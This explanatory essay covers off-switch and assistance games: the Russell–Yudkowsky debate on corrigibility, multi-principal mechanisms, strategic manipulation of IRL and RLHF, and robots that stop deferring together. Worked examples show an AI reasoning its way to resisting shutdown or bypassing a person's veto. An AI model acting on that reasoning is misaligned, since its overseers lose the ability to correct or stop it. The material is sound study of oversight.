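Stuart Russell argued for uncertain machines in *Human Compatible* (2019), written for a general audience. Quanta Magazine (2020) reported his view that AI systems will stay safe because they are uncertain about our preferences and need to look to us for guidance. In the book, Russell requires R to give some probability, however small, to every logically possible human preference, to keep it from becoming certain of something false.

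Russell and Yudkowsky answered each other in comments that Alexander published with his explanation. Russell wrote that R starts with a weak prior and converges gradually, and that while it can still learn more, it acts cautiously, observes and asks permission. He thought MIRI's example could arise only if a designer had told R that people want the universe tiled with paperclips and had given every other possibility a probability of zero.

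Mathematically, this is only partly right. A probability of zero does make an error permanent, but the ice cream example shows that an error can persist even when the probability is nonzero. R also needs a correct model of how behaviour depends on preferences, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved it can't learn from behaviour alone. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a sign error in the reward function has the same effect as a missing possibility.

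Yudkowsky replied that R can stop learning before it is certain. It stops when it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of getting it, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. It can also foresee this and protect itself in the meantime. This is correct too, and the boxes show that R can stop deferring to a fallible person well before it is certain.

Russell answered that the off-switch theorem covers every action, including "do nothing, keep observing". If R isn't sure that H will allow this, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it should ask her. If watching is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem with R continuing. He is right if H is faultless and R allows for the preferences she actually has. Such an H would switch R off only if the consequences of leaving it on, including what it did after it had finished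 learning, were worse for her than shutdown. Yudkowsky's R must either expect H to make mistakes or itself be wrong about what she wants. Both conditions are plausible, but the theorem's assumptions exclude them.

They also disagreed about a robot whose final utility function is slightly wrong. Alexander had written that R would resist shutdown even if its function differed from the human one by only 0.1 per cent. Russell replied that if H still gets 99.9 per cent of the utility she could have had, she is probably far better off than she would be by herself. The claims are compatible, because R can be impossible to switch off and still be very good for H.

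In his reply, Russell measures the error by its result, but a small mistake in a utility function can have a large one. Suppose H values a thousand things equally and R leaves one out. If her utility is the sum of what she gets from each, she loses at most 0.1 per cent. If it is the product, because she can't do without any of them, she could end up with nothing. The designer may not know which kind of mistake R has made until R is running, which is when the switch would be useful.

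Yudkowsky's broader objection was that Russell is solving a different problem. Alexander distinguishes a corrigible AI from a sovereign one, which is so good that nobody needs to stop it. Russell argued that writing a procedure for learning values is real progress over writing down the values themselves, just as using a proven algorithm for square roots is better than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that this was progress towards a sovereign, but wrote that if the programmers left out a line of the procedure, the resulting system wouldn't let them put it back. H can correct R's beliefs about what she wants but not the rule by which R infers them from her behaviour.

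The rest of the dispute is about real systems, and no theorem about the game can settle it. Yudkowsky predicts that any learning rule people now know how to state would end up far from human values, and that maximising the result would destroy everything people care about. He doesn't prove this, and Russell doesn't prove that a workable prior would end up close. Alexander thought the crux was whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that it couldn't correct. The examples above show that this is possible, but not how likely it is.

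Alex Turner, who had spent two summers at Russell's research centre, took a middle position in *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a 2019 review of the book. He thought Russell had partly addressed the problem by proposing that R's set of possible preferences should include the true ones and that R should be able to add features it hadn't considered. Turner allowed that if R's model was right, it might be fine for R to learn everything and then refuse correction.

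He worried more that so many parts had to be "right enough" at once. R needs a good model of human mistakes and beliefs, and it also has to identify, in its own representation of the world, the person whose preferences it is learning. If it picks out something slightly different, it may infer the preferences of something that isn't a person.

Turner preferred an agent that predicts how a person would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the one with the highest predicted rating. His intuition was that errors in these predictions would make the agent less useful without turning it against people. Commenters pointed out that this agent also has to learn what "thinking about it at length" means.

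Finally, Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether anyone could build such a robot. Alexander had reported MIRI's view that nobody knows how to make a modern AI uncertain about its goal, because training rewards behaviour and offers no obvious way to add that uncertainty. Russell answered that this was true, at most, of systems based purely on deep learning, and that programs such as AlphaZero, which plays board games, combine a neural network with an old-fashioned search. Yudkowsky accepted that such programs can pursue clearly defined goals in environments their programmers fully understand. He doubted that anyone could get one to pursue a goal in the outside world, such as making real paperclips instead of producing the right image on a webcam.

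After that exchange, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant to play an assistance game, which counters the claim that nobody can do this with a modern system. But the assistant's goal was an arrangement of blocks in a simulated world, and the program could check every block against that goal, so this is the kind of case Yudkowsky had already accepted.

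## One robot serving several people who disagree

The Minecraft assistant served one player, and R has so far had one H, but real systems often serve more than one person or organisation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of autonomous systems built on language models, lists the developer, the organisation that deploys an agent, its operator and its user as principals who may want different things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues meant even the off-switch game to represent situations with many humans and many machines.

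Two workshop papers, both with the main title *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend assistance games to several people. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) presented the idea at the machine-learning conference ICML, and Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) developed it for NeurIPS later that year. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell co-authored both.

In these games each person has a private reward function. R combines these functions into a single objective with a social welfare function, which might add up everyone's reward (the utilitarian criterion) or count only the reward of whoever is worst off (the egalitarian criterion). But each person cares only about their own reward.

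An H who shares R's objective has no reason to mislead it, but someone whose wishes will be averaged with other people's does. Suppose Ann and Ben share the workshop. Ann likes it at 16 degrees and Ben at 20. R observes the temperature each of them sets on the heater, then keeps the room at the average. If both are honest, they get 18. If Ben sets it to 24, R settles on 20, which is what he wants. Ann can reply by setting it to 8, which brings the average down to 16. R's inference would be sound if both were honest, but each is now choosing a setting to move the average.

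### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

Both papers focus on a case where people first demonstrate what they want by acting in the world, and R then uses all the demonstrations to choose its own behaviour. A mechanism is a rule for turning the demonstrations into R's behaviour. It is called straightforward if each participant has a best strategy whatever the others do. R's averaging rule isn't straightforward, because Ben's best setting depends on Ann's.

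The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that dictatorship is the only straightforward mechanism when a group has three or more possible outcomes, its members may have any preferences over them, and chance plays no part in the decision. In a dictatorship, one person picks the outcome. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two outcomes, where everyone can simply vote for the one they prefer.

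Gibbard's theorem is usually applied to voting, but it covers any procedure in which people's actions jointly determine an outcome, so those actions can be demonstrations instead of votes. Fickinger and colleagues conclude in the ICML paper that if people care much less about the demonstration itself than about what R does afterwards, R can be straightforward only by obeying one person or restricting itself to two possible courses of action.

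Randomness helps a little. Gibbard proved in 1978 that a straightforward mechanism can pick between rules at random, but each rule must still either allow only two outcomes or let one person choose, possibly among lotteries. For example, R could toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Ben sets the temperature. Neither would then gain by lying, but R would never choose the compromise of 18.

Some mechanisms avoid the theorem by restricting which preferences people can have. If a third person joins the workshop and everyone is happier the closer the room is to their own ideal, R can use the median of the requested settings instead of the average. Exaggerating doesn't help, since raising a request that is already above the median leaves the median unchanged. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that this kind of restriction suits real tasks, where someone may like two very different outcomes and dislike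 everything in between.

### Teaching R something false

The ICML paper tests whether people can manipulate maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes noisily rational people. R pools everyone's demonstrations and infers one reward function from them. The optimal behaviour for that reward function has, on average, the same features as the pooled demonstrations. Someone who knows what the other person will demonstrate can therefore work out what to show R. With two people, each person's ideal demonstration has twice the features they want R's behaviour to have, minus the features of the other person's demonstration. Ben used this rule when he set the heater to 2 × 20 − 16 = 24.

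In the experiment, two simulated people each gave R one demonstration on a grid of 5 × 6 squares with three features and a horizon of 40 steps. The second person gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cared only about the first feature, the second person did best by being honest. When the first person cared only about the third feature, which was worthless to the second, the second person did better by exaggerating their preferences in the demonstration, which pulled R's behaviour back towards what they wanted.

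Two hand-picked cases show that the method can be manipulated, but not how often it would be. The second person also had to know the other demonstration and how R learned. Working out the lie isn't a serious obstacle, though. Some voting rules are safe in practice because finding a successful lie takes too much computation, and the NeurIPS paper gives an algorithm that finds one for this kind of IRL in polynomial time. (Strictly, both papers optimise a stand-in for the manipulator's reward, namely how closely the pooled features match the ones they want.)

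The NeurIPS paper's real-world example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues point out that Tay's makers and users wanted different things, as did different groups of users. The pranksters' messages were also both extreme and numerous. The theory addresses how extreme the messages were but not how many there were, because it has each person give R the same number of demonstrations.

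### Taking turns at the controls

The ICML paper then looks for a better mechanism in a simpler setting, which it calls a multi-principal bandit apprentice. (A bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions.) In each round, R either acts or lets one of the people act. Each person knows their own reward for each action. R sees which actions people choose but not the rewards. To make rewards comparable between people, the paper assumes that each person's rewards add up to 1.

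Even honest people pose a problem here. With one perfectly rational person, R can let them choose for a while and then copy them, and it loses nothing (Theorem 5). With several people, that approach can cost the group a fixed amount in every round for as long as R runs (Theorem 6). An example from the NeurIPS paper shows why:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
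| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Action 2 is best for the group, but neither of them ever chooses it. An R that copies the actions it has seen loses 0.2 every round, no matter how long it watches.

Strategic people turn out to be easier to deal with in this setting, because someone who chooses a worse action to mislead R has to live with its result. Suppose each person gets T turns and R then acts once. If Ann's favourite action is worth 0.6 and her next best is worth 0.4, each false choice loses her at least 0.2, while R's single action can't gain her more than 0.6. Lying on more than three turns therefore can't pay. Theorem 7 generalises this. If r is the value of someone's best action and g is the gap to the next best, any strategy in which they are honest on less than a share γ of their turns is worse than honesty once

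T > r / ((1 − γ)g)

The argument assumes that Ann's choices don't affect what the others do on their turns, since they could otherwise reward her for lying.

R can therefore count each person's most frequent action as their vote and take the action with the most votes. To change her vote, Ann would have to lie on at least half of her turns, so if she has more than six turns, she does best by acting honestly whatever the others do. No one is a dictator, and R can choose among more than two actions. But R still learns only what each person likes best, so in the example above it fails to choose the compromise.

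To find compromises, R has to learn more than people's favourites. Another mechanism, in both papers, lets people choose in turn but carries out an action for someone only if they haven't chosen it before, so impatient people work down their lists from the top. A first choice scores 1, a second 1/2, a third 1/3, and at the end R picks an action at random with probabilities proportional to the scores. R also has an overall probability of one half of stopping early and picking any action with equal probability. With M actions, the mechanism's total is on average within a factor on the order of √(M log M) of the best possible.

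That guarantee is for the worst case, and it can be unimpressive in a particular case. With Ann and Ben's rewards, the compromise has at most a one in three chance of being chosen, which is no better than picking at random.

### Making false demonstrations costly

The NeurIPS paper builds on the idea that lying is less attractive when demonstrations have consequences. It calls a mechanism collegial if people get enough of their reward from their own actions rather than from what R does later. Each person then maximises w times the reward from their own demonstration plus the reward from R's behaviour.

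In the heater example, suppose Ben has to work in the room while he demonstrates, and he loses 1 unit of utility per day for each degree the room is away from 20. If he exaggerates by one degree, he loses 1 unit on each day of the demonstration. The exaggeration moves R's setting by half a degree, so he gains at most 0.5 units on each day that R is in charge. Ben therefore stays honest if R runs the heater for less than twice as long as he did. If he demonstrates for a week and R then takes over for a year, he exaggerates.

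Fickinger and colleagues also measured how much consequences help when they are too small to prevent all lying. Three people vote on which of three jobs R should do, and R breaks ties at random. Suppose one voter values the jobs at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two split between her second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, but voting for her second choice gets her 0.4, so she lies. If each person's values add up to 1, a voter can gain by lying if her second choice is worth more than 1/3. This is true of 1/3 of all such sets of values, assuming they are equally likely.

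Now suppose she votes by doing a job herself, and this job matters to her as much as the one R does. Lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, so she is honest. The share of preferences that can lead to a lie falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The ICML paper gives 1/9 as the share that stops being manipulable, but the geometry gives 2/9 for that share and 1/9 for the share that remains manipulable. Real preferences won't be spread evenly, so these fractions are only an illustration.

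Proposition 2 is the stronger claim that if rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, every mechanism is straightforward once w is greater than M. The paper defines M as a limit on the reward for a single step, but people compare whole trajectories. Over T steps, someone who lies could gain as much as TM from R's behaviour and lose only w. For instance, if M is 1, w is 2 and the task lasts 40 steps, someone might give up one unit of reward in the demonstration, a loss of 2, to gain 40 later. The proposition therefore holds only if M limits the reward for the whole trajectory, or if w is greater than TM.

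Even with the larger bound, someone who has two equally good demonstrations can choose between them strategically without losing any reward. Proposition 3 covers rewards that aren't whole numbers by dividing M by the smallest gap between the best reward for a step and any lower one. It has the same problem with trajectories, and the total rewards of two trajectories may also differ by less than that gap.

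In the paper's grid simulation, the second person became honest when w was above 100, and the group's total reward then rose significantly. A weight that high means the person cares far more about the demonstration than about everything R will do afterwards. But people usually want a robot because it will do much more work than they did while teaching it.

Consequences can also distort what people reveal. Fickinger and colleagues argue that Tay would have been fine if it had learned from people's work accounts, because abusive messages would have had consequences for the sender. But people also have reasons to keep honest opinions off those accounts, so R would learn what they are willing to say in front of an employer.

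### A selfish press of the switch

Neither paper includes an off switch, and in 2026 Agrawal and colleagues still list off-switch games with several principals as future work. But an invented example shows what happens when the two problems occur together.

R proposes to clear out a box that Ann and Ben share. Ann values the extra shelf space at +3, and Ben values losing the old magazines inside at −1. R maximises the sum of these values, which is 2 if it clears the box. Ben holds the switch. If R defers, Ben presses it, since he prefers 0 to −1, and the group forgoes 2. R knows all this, so Δ is 0 − 2 = −2 and R clears the box without asking.

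Ben knows what the action will do and what it is worth to him, and he chooses correctly. But Δ depends on how often the person at the switch allows actions that are good according to R's objective, and the reason for a veto doesn't affect it. For this decision, Ben behaves like the human with a randomly reversed utility function in Wängberg and colleagues' model. R therefore has the same incentive to bypass him as to bypass someone who errs.

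Handing the switch to someone else only changes which actions get the wrong answer. Suppose Ben would lose 5 instead of 1, perhaps because the box contains letters. The total is now −2, so R's best alternative to deferring is to switch itself off. The table gives Δ for an R that knows the values:

| Who can stop R | Δ if Ben loses 1 | Δ if Ben loses 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | −2 | 0 |
| Ann | 0 | −2 |
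| Either of them | −2 | 0 |
| Only both together | 0 | −2 |

Uncertainty doesn't necessarily restore the incentive. If R thinks both losses are equally likely, acting is worth zero on average. Ben always presses and Ann never does, so R learns nothing from either, and Δ is zero with either at the switch. Δ would be 1 if the person at the switch knew Ben's loss and cared equally about him and Ann.

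R can still gain by deferring to a selfish person if what is good for them is usually good for the group. Suppose clearing the box is equally likely to be worth +1 or −5 to Ben, while Ann still gains 3. Ben now allows it when the total is 4 and stops it when the total is −2. Deferring to him is worth 2 and acting is worth 1, so Δ is 1.

The remedies for human error don't resolve a conflict of interest. Garber and colleagues showed that R can restore deference by telling H what it has seen, but Ben already knows everything relevant. A careless H might later be glad that R overruled her, but Ben wouldn't be. Benavoli and colleagues consider a similar case, a human with several utilities such as taste and health, but there one person bears all the consequences and can decide how to trade off the utilities.

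Whether R should bypass Ben depends on the social welfare function. The egalitarian criterion values an outcome by the result for whoever does worst, so clearing the box is worth −1 and R would leave it alone, in agreement with Ben's veto. Even under the utilitarian criterion, the answer depends on how R compares Ann's units with Ben's. If his loss should count four times as much, the total becomes −1. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* states that conflicts between principals involve "normative governance choices about whose interests take precedence". R can't learn the answer by watching Ann and Ben, however well it understands each of them.

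#### Votes and payments

Ann and Ben have no reason to lie about the switch, because R either goes ahead or goes off, and Gibbard's theorem applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes. A larger group could settle each proposal by majority vote, and everyone would still do best by voting honestly. But a vote doesn't measure how much people care. If an action is worth +3 to one person and −1 to each of two others, the majority stops it and the group misses a net gain of 1. An R that expected this would have a Δ of −1.

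People have a reason to answer strategically again if they can reject one proposal and wait for another. Suppose R proposes a plan worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and Ben knows that R's next plan would be worth 1 to Ann and 2 to him. If he can say "wait", the extra answer that Freedman and Gleave proposed, he rejects a plan he likes to get one he likes better, and the group's total falls from 4 to 3. There are now three possible outcomes, so the theorem applies again.

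Payments could align Ben's interests with the group's. Economists have designed mechanisms in which people pay for the harm their choices do to others. Here, Ben would pay 3 to press the switch, because that is what Ann would lose. He would then let R clear the box if his own loss was 1 and stop it if his loss was 5. Both choices are right, and R would have no reason to bypass him. Fickinger and colleagues exclude payments from their model. Charging for an off switch would be risky, because whoever sets the price has to know what everyone else would lose. If R sets it and has overestimated the benefit of its plan, it will overcharge people for the switch when they most need to use it.

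### Strategic feedback to language models

The same conflict arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how to maximise the average reward of k labelers who want different things and may answer strategically. A method is strategyproof if answering honestly is each labeler's best strategy whatever the others do.

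They prove that two existing methods for learning from diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the proof, this labeler strongly disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, which gives them far more influence over the model than honest answers would.

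Using only strategyproof methods can also lead to poor results. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's result to show that, with k labelers, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. Collecting more data doesn't raise this limit.

Their compromise resembles the median thermostat. The method estimates how much weight each labeler puts on each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic values consistent with the data. The method is approximately strategyproof, meaning a labeler can still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each labeler makes more comparisons. The policy also approaches the best one as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow, provided there are enough comparisons for each labeler. These results need an extra assumption, roughly that the policy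 can adjust each feature independently of the others.

Medians are much less helpful for a single decision to act or stop, because following the median is then the same as following the majority. This protects R from exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. If three people value an action at +3, −1 and −1, the median is −1 and R stops, even though the total is +1.

A simpler response is to rank the principals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists formal hierarchies of principals among the open research directions, and distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. In Gibbard's terms, a strict ranking is a dictatorship whenever principals disagree, which may be acceptable for an emergency stop. But putting Ben in charge of the switch doesn't change Δ if R still maximises the sum of his and Ann's rewards.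 R's objective has to give weight to Ben's authority as well as his interests.

### Several robots and one human

Another extension of the off-switch game sounds similar but multiplies the robots instead of the people. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, let two robots each choose between two actions or ask H to choose for them. They call the game corrigible if its only Nash equilibrium is for both robots to ask. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.)

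If each robot's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, the results resemble those of the original game. The robots ask for supervision when they are uncertain enough and H is reliable enough. The results are less predictable if the robots think their interests may conflict, as in rock-paper-scissors. In some of these cases, a robot asks for supervision more often as H becomes less rational.

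Dable-Heath and colleagues also consider a robot that defends a computer network against an attacker and can ask H for help. If H is rational and on the robot's side, the robot gains by asking when it is unsure which action is better. If H answers at random, the robot never gains by asking. If H always picks the worse action for the robot, the robot never asks, however uncertain it is. This last H's interests oppose the robot's, but the robot still serves only one set of interests, so it doesn't have to weigh H's against anyone else's.

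Agrawal and colleagues show that two robots that would each defer when alone may both stop deferring when together. In their example, each robot controls an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop either. Each robot expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. Alone, each expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching, so it asks. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60. When both robots are present, one that asks lets the manager run only the other's campaign, which the asking robot expects to be harmful. In the only equilibrium where neither robot randomises, both launch without asking.

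The robots in this example share the objective of maximising the firm's profit and disagree only about the facts. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the value of running both campaigns were the sum of their separate values, robots that would defer alone would also defer together.

An earlier version of Agrawal and colleagues' paper comes closer to a conflict between principals. It describes two nations whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each nation gets 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by doing what the other does, so both waiting and both acting are equilibria. The two governments may want different things, but each has its own AI system and off switch.
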